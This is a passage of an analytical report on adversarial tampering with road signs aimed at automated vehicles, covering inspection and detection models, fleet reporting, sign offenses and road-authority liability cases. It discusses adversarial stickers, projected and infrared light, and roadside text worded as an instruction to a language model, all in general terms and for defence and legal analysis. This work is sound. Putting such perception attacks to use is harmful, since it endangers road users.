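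These figures give a rough estimate of how long a vandalized sign stays up. If the numbers are stable, the average time until repair, in years, is the share of signs that are vandalized at any moment divided by the share vandalized each year. Dividing Utah's 1.5% by North Carolina's 3% gives about six months, and dividing it by Iowa's 10% gives about 55 days. The states define damage differently, and the Utah operator may have counted marks that a crew would leave alone, so the true time could be well outside this range.

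Ordinary vandals also choose different targets than an attacker would. In Utah, 53% of the vandalized signs were warning signs, and the rate on rural roads was more than twice the urban rate. In North Carolina, 66% of the vandalized signs had paintball marks, 26% had bullet holes and 8% had egg on them. An attacker would more likely put stickers on a city's stop signs and speed limit signs. The surveys therefore show how much repair work authorities already have, but give little evidence of how often adversarial tampering occurs.

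### Counting the vehicles that pass

The number of automated vehicles that pass a tampered sign before the authority repairs it is

passes = N × (W + R)

where N is the number of automated passes per day, W is the average number of days until someone finds the tampering, and R is the number of days that the repair then takes.

If inspections are T days apart, tampering happens on average halfway between two of them, so the next inspection is T/2 days away. If an inspector notices the tampering with probability q, there will be an average of 1/q − 1 failed inspections first, each adding T days. This gives

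W = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

The table assumes 1,000 automated passes a day and a two-day repair.

| Inspection | Average days until discovery | Automated passes before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 547.5 | 549,500 |
| Yearly | 182.5 | 184,500 |
| Yearly, noticing half of the tampering | 547.5 | 549,500 |
| Weekly | 3.5 | 5,500 |
| Daily | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Daily, noticing one case in ten | 9.5 | 11,500 |

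Daily inspection reduces the number of times vehicles pass a tampered sign by a factor of 74 compared with yearly inspection. Frequency matters much more than accuracy here, since a daily check that detects only one case in 183 finds tampering as quickly, on average, as a perfect yearly inspection. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of detecting the tampering. If an inspector mistakes a sticker for harmless graffiti, or a camera's software has the weakness that the sticker exploits, repeating the check may never help.

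The sign maintenance program that best keeps signs bright can be the worst at catching tampering. Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues compared programs and favored replacing every sign every seven years, because this leaves no old signs in place at a fairly low cost. If nobody inspected the signs between replacements, a sticker would stay up for an average of three and a half years, and about 1.3 million automated vehicles would pass it.

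Once detection is fast, the repair causes most of the delay. With daily detection and a 30-day repair, 30,500 automated vehicles would pass the sign before it is fixed. The authority can reduce the danger sooner by marking the sign as suspect in a rule register, so that vehicles with a current copy rely on the register until a crew arrives.

These are counts of passes. Crashes would be rarer, because a pattern that fools one model of car affects only a fraction of passes, and most vehicles that miss a stop sign do not meet cross traffic.

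Authorities could not afford to send crews past every sign each day. North Carolina maintains about 78,000 miles of road. Driving all of it once at 30 mph would take 2,600 hours, or 325 eight-hour shifts, and checking the signs that face the other way would require a second trip.

### Cars as inspectors

Vehicles with cameras already pass many signs every day. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (April 2026) announced a pilot in which the company's robotaxis report potholes to cities and state transportation departments through a free data service from the navigation company Waze. The pilot began in five metropolitan areas, including Phoenix and Austin, where Waymo had already found about 500 potholes. Drivers who use Waze can also see the reports and confirm or correct them. San Jose's mayor said the city was also using cameras on its own vehicles to detect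 objects.

The pilot does not include signs, although Waymo says it will explore sharing other data. Signs would be harder than potholes because a car can physically detect a pothole but gets no physical signal when it misses a stop sign. It needs a map, a register or data from its own earlier trips to determine that a sign should be there.

Software can find and identify signs in ordinary street images. A system that researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne trained on Google Street View pictures detected signs with almost 96% accuracy and identified their type with almost 98%, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Australian university uses Google Street View to manage roadside infrastructure*. These figures don't measure how well the system would notice a small sticker, and Street View pictures can be years old. In the exposure model, collecting images more often matters more than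 a few extra percentage points of accuracy.

False alarms are a problem even when a system only checks for missing signs. If it missed 4% of signs, one survey of Utah's 97,000 would falsely report about 3,900 as missing. Requiring three misses in a row would cut this to about six if the misses were independent. They often would not be, because a branch that hides a sign in one survey can hide it in the next. Those reports would still be useful, since a crew should trim the branch.

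A fleet can also detect tampering that no single car would detect. Suppose that 1,000 automated vehicles pass a registered stop sign each day and their cameras normally miss it 3% of the time, or about 30 times a day. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 50. If someone adds a sticker that hides the sign from a model that makes up a tenth of the vehicles, the misses rise to about 127 a day. The fleet's operator can tell from this jump that something has changed, even though the sign may look normal to an inspector.

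Manufacturers would have to pool their data for this to work well, because an attack on one brand's software shows up only in that brand's records. But a company may not want to reveal which signs its cars misread. Publishing the reports, as Waze does with potholes, would be unwise because attackers could use a public map of misread signs to learn which of their patterns worked.

Privacy is easier to protect because, although street cameras record faces, license plates and homes, a sign report needs only a cropped picture of the sign, its position, the time and the software's reading. The company could delete the rest unless the vehicle has detected a possible attack and investigators need the full images. The rules should set a time limit for keeping those images and specify who may see them.

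Someone also has to act on the reports. Waymo describes no duty or deadline for cities to respond to its pothole data. A report can give an authority legal notice of a defect, so an authority that cannot send a crew quickly may prefer not to receive reports. A data-sharing agreement should therefore name the office that receives the reports and provide staff to check them.

### Testing whether a machine can read a sign

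An authority could add a test of machine readability to its inspections. *Toward automated traffic sign condition evaluation utilizing vehicle-mounted cameras and LIDAR*, a master's thesis, shows how part of this might work. A vehicle-mounted camera and lidar record signs, and a fine-tuned language model describes each sign's legibility, color, shape and surroundings. Yes-or-no answers about these four categories give the sign a score out of four. This could help an authority decide which faded or bent signs to replace first. But the categories only cover visible condition, so a stop sign with a few small strips on it could still score well.

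A more direct test would drive a camera toward the sign and record where several recognition programs first read it correctly. On a 30 mph street, the sign would fail if any program had not read it correctly by 30 meters away, the distance a car needs to stop gently. Choosing the programs is difficult. In the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues, patterns computed against research models rarely fooled production cars. A test that used only research models could therefore fail signs that production cars read well and pass a sign that fools one brand of car. Manufacturers would have to run the test on their own software and report the results.

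Comparing each sign with an earlier photograph of it, or with the standard design, can reveal a new sticker without anyone having to predict which software the sticker would fool. Uniform sign designs make the comparison easier. Dirt, shadows and snow would cause false alarms, so a person would have to check the pictures. Photographs cannot replace the brightness check, because FHWA does not accept photographs or video for assessing retroreflectivity.

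### Materials that resist or reveal tampering

Manufacturers sell clear overlays that protect a sign's face from paint and from the solvents that remove it. With an overlay, a crew can often clean a sign instead of replacing it, which shortens the repair. But people can still put stickers on many of these overlays, and a vehicle will misread the sign until someone removes the stickers. Any overlay also has to keep the sign bright enough at night.

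Special fasteners make signs harder to steal or turn. Some nuts need an unusual tool, and some bolts have heads that snap off once a worker tightens them. A line of brittle paint across a bolt and its bracket cracks if anyone loosens the bolt, so an inspector can see the tampering. These measures help human drivers as much as automated vehicles, because a stolen or twisted sign misleads both, but they don't stop people from putting stickers on signs.

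Mounting signs higher may help prevent stickers. Khalilikhah and Heaslip found that vandals had damaged 2.46% of signs in Utah mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road but only 0.12% of those above 10 feet. Part of the difference probably comes from location, since many high signs hang over freeways, where vandals have trouble reaching them. But raising an ordinary stop sign to 10 feet would put it further outside the beam of a car's headlights.

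### Tampering that leaves no trace

An inspector can see a projected pattern only while it is switched on, and infrared light only with a suitable camera.

Suppose an attacker projects a visible pattern for one hour a day, and a patrol passes once a week at a random time. Each patrol has a 1 in 24 chance of seeing the pattern, so by the formula above, detection would take about 165 days on average. A fleet that made 1,000 passes a day, spread evenly, would pass about 42 times during that hour. It could detect the attack on the first day if its cameras recorded the pattern and someone compared the readings.

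The flickering-lamp attack is harder to find this way because the attacker tunes it to one vehicle's camera. Other vehicles may record a clean sign, so the only evidence may be in the target's stored images. A vehicle should therefore save its images whenever its reading of a sign conflicts with its map or a register.

Sign inspections also overlook false signs on private property. An inspector working from the authority's sign register has no reason to check a billboard, even if cars have been braking for it. Vehicles could help the authority find the billboard by reporting any sign they detect that is not in the register.

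### What an inspection rule should contain

Ontario's *Minimum Maintenance Standards for Municipal Highways* (2002, since amended) are a useful model. They call for yearly brightness inspections of regulatory and warning signs, no more than 16 months apart. Separate patrols look for other faults, from three times a week on the busiest roads to once every 30 days on quiet ones. A road with a 50 km/h limit and 10,000 vehicles a day gets a weekly patrol. If a tenth of those vehicles were automated, the road would match the weekly row in the exposure table. Patrols can be electronic, so a city might be able to use camera data.

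In Ontario, if a stop sign is "illegible, improperly oriented, obscured or missing", the municipality should send someone as soon as practicable after it becomes aware of the problem. For most other regulatory and warning signs, it has 7 to 30 days, depending on the road. If a scheduled patrol should have found a fault that nobody had reported, the time counts from when that patrol was due, according to Canadian Lawyer's *See how Ontario's minimum maintenance standards define municipal liability*. Texas sets no number of days. Under TxDOT's *Maintenance Policy*, crews should repair or replace damaged regulatory and warning signs "as soon as possible".

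Ontario's wording would not clearly cover a stop sign that drivers can read but some automated vehicles cannot. A rule for roads with automated vehicles would need to cover such signs.

| Part of the rule | What it could say |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A sign is missing, turned, covered or illegible; it has any unauthorized mark; or vehicles misread it much more often than usual |
| Deadline | For stop, yield and wrong-way signs, a visit within one day and a repair within two more; for other signs, 7 to 30 days depending on the road |
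| Record | Time and source of the report, a photograph before cleaning, what the crew found and removed, and the time of the repair |
| Responsible person | A named official, with a deputy, who receives reports from the public, police and vehicle fleets and can send a crew |

The deadlines are suggestions, and a small town may not be able to meet them at weekends. It could ask the police to guard a junction or put up a temporary stop sign until a crew is available.

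The rule also needs to cover a visit that finds nothing wrong. If vehicles have repeatedly misread a sign that looks clean, the official should keep the report open and ask the manufacturer for the vehicles' images. The crew should look for lamps or projectors nearby and return at the hour when the misreadings occurred. If the crew members do find a sticker, they should photograph it in place, remove it and keep it, because its printing or a fingerprint on it may help police find whoever put it there.

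## The person who tampers

If police identify someone who may have tampered with a sign, prosecutors need an offense that covers the act and proof that this person committed it. In a Florida case about a missing stop sign, the law covered the act but the proof was weak.

### Three deaths at a Florida intersection

Shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996, a car carrying three 18-year-olds entered an intersection in Hillsborough County without stopping. A tractor-trailer with the right of way hit it, and all three died. Investigators found the intersection's stop sign lying on the ground nearby.

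According to the Florida District Court of Appeal's opinion in *Miller v. State* (2001), rumors led investigators to Thomas Miller and two friends, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie. The three admitted stealing many signs, all from within five miles of the crash, but consistently denied touching this one, and no direct evidence linked them to it. The prosecution argued that they had begun to take it and then left it on the ground, as they had sometimes done with other signs when a vehicle approached. In 1997, a jury convicted all three of grand theft and of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. The judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

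The appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in February 2001, in Miller's case and the companion cases *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001), because of the prosecutor's closing argument. According to testimony, the stop sign was still up the day before the crash, and the defendants said they had taken the other signs on a Friday several days earlier. Only one witness, a friend of theirs, put the thefts on the day before the crash, and he qualified this with "I believe". The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". She also told jurors to watch Miller's eyes in a police video, treating a deputy's testimony about body language as expert evidence. The defense had not objected at the time, so the court could reverse only for a fundamental error. It found one because the case was so close.

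The ruling does not prevent prosecutors from treating the removal of a stop sign as manslaughter. The court held that the circumstantial evidence was just enough for a jury to consider, and that the jury should also decide whether the missing sign caused the crash. One of the three judges disagreed about the evidence and would have ordered an acquittal.

The case weakened further outside the appeal. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the friend testified after the verdict that he had lied about the date because the prosecutor threatened him, which she denied. Several people testified that they had seen the sign down days before the crash. Another witness had seen a truck backing toward the sign the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he returned, so the truck may have knocked it down. The state attorney's office dropped the manslaughter charges in May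 2001. The theft convictions were also dismissed after the three did community service.

Images from camera-equipped vehicles could have shown when the sign fell. If 1,000 of these vehicles passed an intersection each day at even intervals, one would pass about every 86 seconds, and their stored images would date the fall to within minutes. Police would have to ask for the images before the companies deleted them.

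A sticker would also make a case harder to prove. A missing stop sign explains why a driver did not stop, but prosecutors would have to show that a sticker fooled the software of the car that crashed. They would also have to show what the accused knew or intended. Anyone who takes down a stop sign should know that drivers may run the intersection, but someone who puts a band's logo on one may not know that a camera could then misread it. Someone who designs a patch to fool cars, hoping to kill people, could face a murder charge.

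### Sign offenses, stickers and light

Many places make it an offense to interfere with a road sign, so prosecutors can bring charges even if no one dies. Some of these offenses depend on what happens to the sign, and others on the danger to road users.

American state laws mostly take the first approach. Section 316.0775 of the Florida Statutes prohibits altering, defacing, injuring, knocking down or removing an official traffic control device without lawful authority. A sticker probably defaces a sign even if drivers ignore it. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code is clearer because it prohibits attaching any material to a sign. A prosecutor there would not have to show that any person or vehicle misread the sign.

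Shining light on a sign is harder to fit into these laws, since it attaches nothing to the sign and does not alter it. Section 21466 of the California code prohibits placing a light where it prevents a driver from readily recognizing a sign. That could cover a bright visible projection, but infrared light does not hinder a human driver, and a court might decide that an empty robotaxi has no driver.

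England and Wales take the second approach. Section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, puts something on or over a road, interferes with a vehicle, or interferes "directly or indirectly" with traffic equipment. Doing so is an offense only if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years.

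The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the act caused a crash. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, someone put a road sign on the carriageway, and a car ended up against a tree. Tire marks suggested that the driver had swerved suddenly, but the court held that the offense did not require a link between the sign and the crash. LCCSA (2006), an association of London criminal lawyers, summarizes the test as whether a reasonable bystander, motorist or not, would see an obvious danger.

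A bystander would see no danger in a few strips on a readable stop sign. But under section 22A, a court also considers any circumstances that the accused is shown to have known. An attacker who had tested the strips on a car's software could therefore be guilty, while a prankster who put up identical strips would not be. Files on the attacker's laptop might be evidence of the testing. The same reasoning applies to shining a lamp on a sign, because "indirectly" seems broad enough to include it.

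Section 22A does not apply in Scotland. The Scottish Law Commission considered extending it there in a joint consultation on automated vehicles with the Law Commission of England and Wales. Their final recommendations (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2022) included an aggravated version of the offense, with a heavier penalty, for England and Wales.

Under section 315b of the German Criminal Code, a person commits an offense by impairing road safety in a way that endangers someone's life or health, or valuable property. The person must do this by destroying, damaging or removing installations or vehicles, by creating obstacles, or by a similar and equally dangerous intervention. German courts look for something close to an accident, in which it was largely luck that nobody came to harm. A sticker or a light could count as a similar intervention, but the full offense would need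 such a near miss. Attempts are also punishable, so an attacker whose patch failed could still face a charge if prosecutors could prove the intent.

| Law | Sticker that drivers ignore | Light that leaves no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, section 316.0775 | Probably covered, as defacing the sign | Doubtful |
| California, section 21464 | Covered | Probably not covered |
| England and Wales, section 22A | Covered if the accused knew of the danger | The same |
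| Germany, section 315b | Covered if it caused a near miss, or as an attempt | The same |

A state could fill the gap in American law by prohibiting people from knowingly interfering with how a driver or a driving automation system perceives a sign. The word "knowingly" would protect someone who hangs Christmas lights near a junction. Existing state laws would still be an easier way to prosecute people who put stickers on signs, because prosecutors would not have to prove anything about software.

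### Whether tricking a car is hacking

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by the law professor Ryan Calo and colleagues, examines whether computer-crime law is a suitable way to deal with an attack on a car's software. Three of his colleagues on the paper had worked on the 2017 stop sign stickers. Its examples include a person who defaces a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit, and a shoplifter whose makeup defeats face recognition.

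The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote with break-ins in mind. Several of its offenses require someone to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. A person who puts a sticker on a sign never enters the car's computer, and the car's camera photographs whatever is in front of it, as its maker intended. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made it harder to apply these offenses to tampering, because the Supreme Court asked whether a computer's "gates" were open or closed to the user, and a sticker does not open a gate.

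The Act also makes it an offense, even without access, to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that an adversarial patch is information, that the camera carries it into the computer, and that the wrong reading impairs the system's integrity. The defense would reply that the software was unchanged and ran as written, and that light bouncing off a sign is not a transmission.

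The defense seems to have the better argument about stickers, partly because the prosecutor's reading has no obvious limit and could make it a computer crime to wear makeup to avoid face recognition. The prosecutor's case is stronger for roadside text of the kind Burbano and colleagues tested, since a sign worded as an instruction to a language model is close to a "command" in the ordinary sense.

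Calo and colleagues warn that if the law does not count tricking a model as hacking, some harmful acts may go unpunished, and companies may have less reason to secure their models against them. They also warn that if the law does count it, researchers who look for these weaknesses may fear prosecution and stop. Much of the evidence about real cars comes from such research, including the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues.

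For signs, the first danger is smaller than it looks, because sign laws and homicide laws apply whether or not the attacker is a hacker. The gap matters most for attacks that use light, in states whose laws protect only the sign itself. Computer-crime law fits attacks on the digital sources much better, because someone who breaks into a roadside unit, or uses a stolen login to change a rule register, has accessed a computer without authorization.

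### Cones and eggs in Denver

Prosecutors in Denver had ample evidence of what had happened but doubted that it was a crime. Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man has since thrown eggs at its vehicles about 30 times. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes how he pulls his car in front of a robotaxi and boxes it in with cones, which its software treats as marking a closed area. The cones are real and the vehicle reads them correctly, so the weakness is in how it responds.

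A spokesman for the district attorney's office first told the *Denver Post* that the office did not believe there had been a crime, because there had been no damage. He told Denverite that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Waymo put its costs at up to about $2,000, including cleaning. Carter (2026), in *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, reported on November 28 that the man was not being charged. On December 3, Stumpf said that the investigation was still open and the man had not been identified, although police had pictures of him and knew which company owned his car.

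San Francisco prosecutors have charged a man with vandalizing Waymo cars, but that case involved provable damage. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of damage above $400 and one count of lesser damage by someone with earlier convictions. If Waymo's $2,000 figure for Denver covers all 30 incidents, the average is about $67 per incident, well below $400.

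Damage is a poor measure of the harm the cones cause, because a trapped robotaxi can block a street or delay an ambulance without being damaged. Colorado's offense of obstructing a highway, under section 18-9-107 of its Revised Statutes, fits better because it does not require damage. The cones may also be unauthorized traffic control devices. Section 22A in England would be less useful here, because boxing in a slow car on a quiet street may not be obviously dangerous.

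Some of the newest rules put the burden on the companies. California will fine them if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). If the rule has no exception for outside interference, a company could owe a fine for a vehicle that a stranger had trapped. The fine gives companies a good reason to free stuck vehicles quickly, but it doesn't discourage people from trapping them with cones.

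### Paying for the harm

The tamperer is also liable to anyone they injure. Someone who hides a stop sign can foresee a collision, so a negligence claim is straightforward in principle, and a claim for intentional harm may also be possible. A criminal conviction can make a civil claim easier to prove, and the court may order the offender to pay the victims.

Collecting damages is much harder. In Florida, the prosecution never established who or what took the sign down, and in Denver police could not name a man they had on video. Even an identified tamperer is unlikely to have enough money. The three Florida defendants were 19 and 20 when charged and shared a mobile home. Damages for three deaths could run to millions of dollars. Liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer is less likely to pay for a more deliberate attack.

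An injured person will therefore usually bring claims against others as well, and they may argue that the tamperer's crime relieves them of responsibility.

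## When the road authority is liable

When an injured person sues the road authority instead of the tamperer, the authority is often immune unless a statute allows the claim. Each US state sets its own limits.

### The claim in California

California's public bodies are liable for injuries only where a statute provides for it. For roads, the main one is section 835 of the *California Government Code*. An injured person has to prove that:

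1. the public property was in a dangerous condition at the time
2. the condition was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to count in law
3. the condition created a foreseeable risk of that kind of injury
4. an employee's negligent or wrongful act created the condition, or the authority had notice of it early enough to protect people

*There should have been a stop sign* (2014), by the plaintiffs' lawyers Bentley and Schuetze, explains that a condition is legally "dangerous" only if it creates a substantial risk when people use the property with due care and in a foreseeable way. A junction is not dangerous merely because a driver who was texting missed its stop sign.

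Section 835.2 of the code describes two kinds of notice. An authority has actual notice if it knew of the condition and knew, or should have known, that it was dangerous. It has constructive notice if the condition was so obvious, and lasted so long, that a careful authority would have discovered both the condition and its danger. The court can consider whether a reasonable inspection system would have found the condition, weighing the cost of inspecting against the likelihood and size of the danger. An authority would probably have constructive notice of a stop sign missing from a busy street for two months, but probably not of one missing for two hours.

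Once it has notice, the authority needs time to act. It can defend itself under section 835.4 by showing that its response was reasonable given the time it had and the cost of doing more. Temporary protection at the junction can count as a response, even without a full repair.

The tamperer's crime does not usually defeat a claim against the road authority. Bentley and Schuetze cite a case in which a student, attacked in a college parking lot, could sue the college for leaving foliage untrimmed. They also cite the California Supreme Court's rule that two separate wrongful acts can both be proximate causes of one injury. The authority can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the tamperer. If the jury does, the authority owes less for pain and suffering, but under California's Proposition 51 it can still owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings.

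### Missing signs and hidden signs

In California, a missing stop sign is one of the hardest dangerous-condition cases to win. Under section 830.4 of the Government Code, a place is not dangerous merely because the authority failed to provide a stop sign. Justice Puglia applied this rule in *City of South Lake Tahoe v. Superior Court* (1998) to a sign that had been standing earlier the same day.

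A crash at about 1:30 p.m. had knocked down the stop sign. At about 5:45 p.m., a visitor from Santa Cruz drove through the junction without stopping and hit the car of a local man, who was relying on the sign to hold back cross traffic. The appeal court ruled for the city without a trial. The city had no duty to put up the sign and could have removed it at any time, so it did not matter that an accident had removed it. By this reasoning, the city would probably have won even if the sign had been down for a month. The court left open whether the result would differ if the city had formally designated the local man's street a through highway.

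An authority that installs a sign can, however, be liable if the sign is or becomes a trap. Puglia distinguished two earlier cases in which a stop sign installed by the authority misled drivers, one because trees and shrubs hid it and the other because it stood too far from where drivers had to stop. A California city may therefore be less exposed to liability if a thief takes the whole sign than if a vandal leaves it standing but unreadable. A sticker leaves the sign in place, so section 830.4 might not protect the city.

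Under section 101.060 of the *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (1985), when a third person removes or destroys a sign, the government is liable only if it fails to correct this within a reasonable time after actual notice. In *State Ex Rel. Dept. of Highways v. Gonzalez* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court applied the rule to a crash in Hidalgo County that killed Maria Gonzalez and three passengers on a Sunday in February 1987. According to Justice Baker's opinion, vandals had knocked down or removed the junction's stop signs at least six times in the previous 17 days. The state had replaced them promptly each time and had begun inspecting twice a day, but only on weekdays.

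An off-duty employee saw both signs standing on Saturday afternoon. At about 9:30 on Sunday morning, a motorist noticed that there were no signs, but she had never been there before and did not know that there should be any. The crash happened five hours later. A jury found the state negligent, but the Supreme Court reversed because nobody had told the state that the signs were down that day, and it was not enough that the state knew vandals kept removing them. Under a rule like California's section 835.2, the six earlier removals would at least have helped the families argue that weekend inspections were worth their cost.

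How the Texas rule applies to a sticker is less clear, because a sticker neither removes nor destroys a sign. The families' lawyers could argue that a sticker, like a branch in front of the sign, is a defect in the sign's "condition", for which the statute requires notice but not "actual" notice. But Baker wrote that the actual-notice rule covers claims arising from third-party vandalism.

Ohio's Supreme Court has ruled both ways on stop signs blocked by plants. In 2016, it held that the city of Findlay was not immune over a sign hidden by a tree. A police officer had testified that the foliage made the sign hard to see and that a similar crash had happened there the year before (WVXU, *Ohio Supreme Court rules city Findlay does not have immunity*). In 2018, the court protected the city of Campbell, where the plants blocking the view grew near the sign but not on it (WOSU, *Ohio Supreme Court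 Rules Cities Not Liable For Partially-Blocked Stop Signs*, 2018). A sticker is on the sign, so leaving it there looks more like a failure to repair the sign than leaving Campbell's plants did.

### Decisions and upkeep

Courts generally give an authority more protection for its policy decisions than for its maintenance. In *Gonzalez*, the families argued that the state could have installed the signs differently, added more signs, sent more patrols or opened a 24-hour hotline. Baker treated all of these as discretionary decisions, so the state was immune even if the ideas were good. Replacing a sign after someone reports it missing is not discretionary in this sense.

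In California, section 830.6 protects a road's design if someone with authority approved it in advance and there is substantial evidence that it was reasonable. Bentley and Schuetze describe three limits on this protection:

- It does not cover poor upkeep. A city could not use it where a clogged drainage system had helped cause a flood.
- It covers only decisions that someone actually made.
- It can end if physical conditions change, the authority has notice of the resulting danger, and it has had a reasonable time to respond.

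Under the last limit, a large increase in robotaxis on a street might count as a change in physical conditions, since heavier traffic can. A carmaker's software update that makes its vehicles worse at reading signs probably would not, because the update changes nothing physical on the road.

In *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes*, the California Supreme Court held that an authority may have to warn of a danger even when it has immunity for the design that created it. Under section 830.8 of the *California Code, Government Code* (FindLaw's copy), the duty to warn covers dangers that a careful person would not notice. Infrared light on a sign is such a danger. A roadside warning would do little for a vehicle that misreads the sign, but a notice to fleet operators might help.

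### The manual as evidence

Whether an authority followed the sign manual can be evidence of whether it took enough care. In a 1971 California case that Bentley and Schuetze describe, a sign warning of a landslide area was 24 inches wide, did not reflect light, and stood 320 feet from the slide. The state's manual called for a reflective 30-inch sign 400 feet away. The court held that the state could be liable for the inadequate sign.

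A road authority that departs from its manual is legally safer if it records the reason. In another case, the state rebuilt a highway with a narrower shoulder and no guardrail, although its traffic manual required a guardrail there. The engineer who approved the plans had the power to depart from the manual, but the state could not show that he had considered doing so, so its claim to design immunity failed.

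The Ohio First District Court of Appeals (2019) explained that a sign counts as part of the public road, and so falls within the road-repair exception to immunity, only if the state's manual makes it mandatory. In Judge Waite's opinion in *Emmerling v. Mahoning Cty. Bd. of Commrs* (2017), a wrongful-death claim failed because the signs at issue were not mandatory.

Ignoring Part 5 of the MUTCD, which is mostly Guidance for agencies that opt in, is therefore unlikely to be negligence by itself. In Ohio, a recommendation would not make a sign mandatory. In California, a plaintiff's expert could cite Part 5 as evidence of what careful agencies do, and the authority would reply that it never opted in. That reply is weaker for an agency that has made a public commitment. WisDOT, Wisconsin's transportation department, has said it will review its traffic control devices to account for machine vision.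 If it found a problem and did nothing, the review could be used as evidence against it.

Few lawsuits have tested these questions. Wyatt (2019), in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles*, describes a suit against the carmaker and the state of California after a semi-automated car hit a crash attenuator, a roadside cushion that absorbs impacts. The claim against the state was an ordinary one, that it had maintained the attenuator badly. Wyatt thought the case raised the broader question of whether authorities must adapt their roads to automated vehicles, but did not predict an answer.

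A proposal in NCUTCD's 2026 review would delete words such as "dangerous" from Part 5 of the MUTCD because of their implications for liability. The committee's council approved the review item in June, according to *Chair's Message* (Boudreau, 2026), which lists the item by title and does not give the final wording. The MUTCD has not changed, and FHWA's next substantive revision will need public comment.

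Deleting the word "dangerous" from the national manual would not change the legal test in California, where the statute defines a dangerous condition, but it could make a claim harder to prove. If the manual described a worn or obscured sign as dangerous for automated vehicles, an injured person could argue that every authority should have known of the danger. Deletion would also leave engineers without a plain warning about the hazard.

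### A sign that only machines misread

Courts do not seem to have decided whether a sign that people read easily, but machines misread, is a dangerous condition.

The authority's best argument is that the test assumes a driver who takes due care. A careful driver who sees a stop sign with a few adversarial strips will stop. Someone using Level 2 driver assistance is still the driver, so the same applies to them. The manufacturer chose to sell software that cannot read a legible sign, and the authority has no control over that software.

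This argument is weaker for a vehicle with nobody driving. A passenger in the back seat of a robotaxi is using the road carefully, and the driver on the cross street may have done nothing wrong. Section 835.2 also refers to uses of public property that the authority actually knew about, and a city with hundreds of robotaxis knows that they use its roads. The manufacturer's fault would not necessarily protect the city either. In *Cordova v. City of Los Angeles* (2015), a negligent driver had knocked another car into a tree on the city's median. The California Supreme Court held that the victims' parents did not have to prove that the tree had caused the driver's negligence.

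The risk must also be substantial. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from 100 automated vehicles a day, and one in 500 of them collides with cross traffic. That is a collision about every five days, which no court would call trivial. If the sticker affected only one vehicle a day, there would be a collision about every 16 months, and it would be less obvious whether the risk was substantial.

On balance, a sticker that reliably prevents a robotaxi fleet from detecting a stop sign should count as a dangerous condition on streets where the authority knows the fleet operates. Most claims would still fail because the authority had no notice of the danger. A few strips on a readable sign are not obviously dangerous, so even an inspector who saw them might have no reason to know that they mattered. Projected light is even harder to discover.

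### What codes and fleet alerts change

Machine-only codes and reports from vehicle fleets would weaken the authority's defense in different ways.

An authority that never adds codes to its signs is probably not liable for leaving them out, since in California it is not liable merely for failing to put up a stop sign. Once it installs codes and invites carmakers to rely on them, the cases on misleading signs become relevant. If its sign shop prints the wrong speed limit in a code, an employee's negligence has created the condition, so the injured person does not have to prove that the authority had notice of it.

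A fleet operator's report can give a city notice it would otherwise lack. If the operator says that its vehicles keep missing a particular stop sign, the city knows that something is wrong and that it is dangerous. The table is based on the assumptions that no inspector would recognize the sticker, that it stays up for a year unless someone reports it, and that a court considers three days a reasonable time for repair.

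| Situation | Days the sign misleads vehicles | Days on which the authority could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 365 | 0 |
| Report on the first day, repair after 30 days | 30 | 27 |
| Report on the first day, repair after 3 days | 3 | 0 |

Even if the repair is slow, the report reduces the danger by 92%, but it also exposes the authority to claims it would not otherwise face.

In *Calabrese v City of Albany* (2024), New York's highest court held that online reports from residents could count as written notice of a street defect. A motorcyclist had crashed at the defect in July 2019, after residents reported a problem there through SeeClickFix, a service the city encouraged them to use. Albany's law allowed claims over such defects only if someone had given the city written notice. Users had accepted terms saying that a report was not legal notice, but the court held that the terms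 did not cancel notice that met the law's requirements. Telephone complaints that staff typed into the same system did not count.

Several cities had warned the court that such a ruling would force them to accept more liability or abandon the service. Within two days of the decision, Albany had taken the service offline, WAMC reported in *City of Albany pauses See-Click-Fix website after lawsuit from injured motorcyclist* (2024). The mayor wanted the law to require notice by first-class mail. The city changed its law in January 2025, and residents were using the service again by March. Dozens of other municipalities were considering similar changes, according to Spectrum News 1's *Dozens of N.Y. localities eye stricter liability laws* (2025).

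Albany therefore kept the reports but removed their legal effect. An authority could do the same with fleet reports, but that would remove some of the pressure to act on them, as the motorcyclist's lawyer argued about the Albany law. A better rule would count a fleet report as notice only after a fixed period, such as three days for a stop sign. An authority that responded in time would have no extra liability.

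*Calabrese* does not settle whether fleet reports would count as notice under existing laws. The case concerned a road surface, and a court would first have to decide whether a local notice law covers signs. Garcia also noted that Albany's system did not send reports through a third party. Waymo's pothole reports reach cities through Waze, so a city could argue that *Calabrese* does not apply to them.

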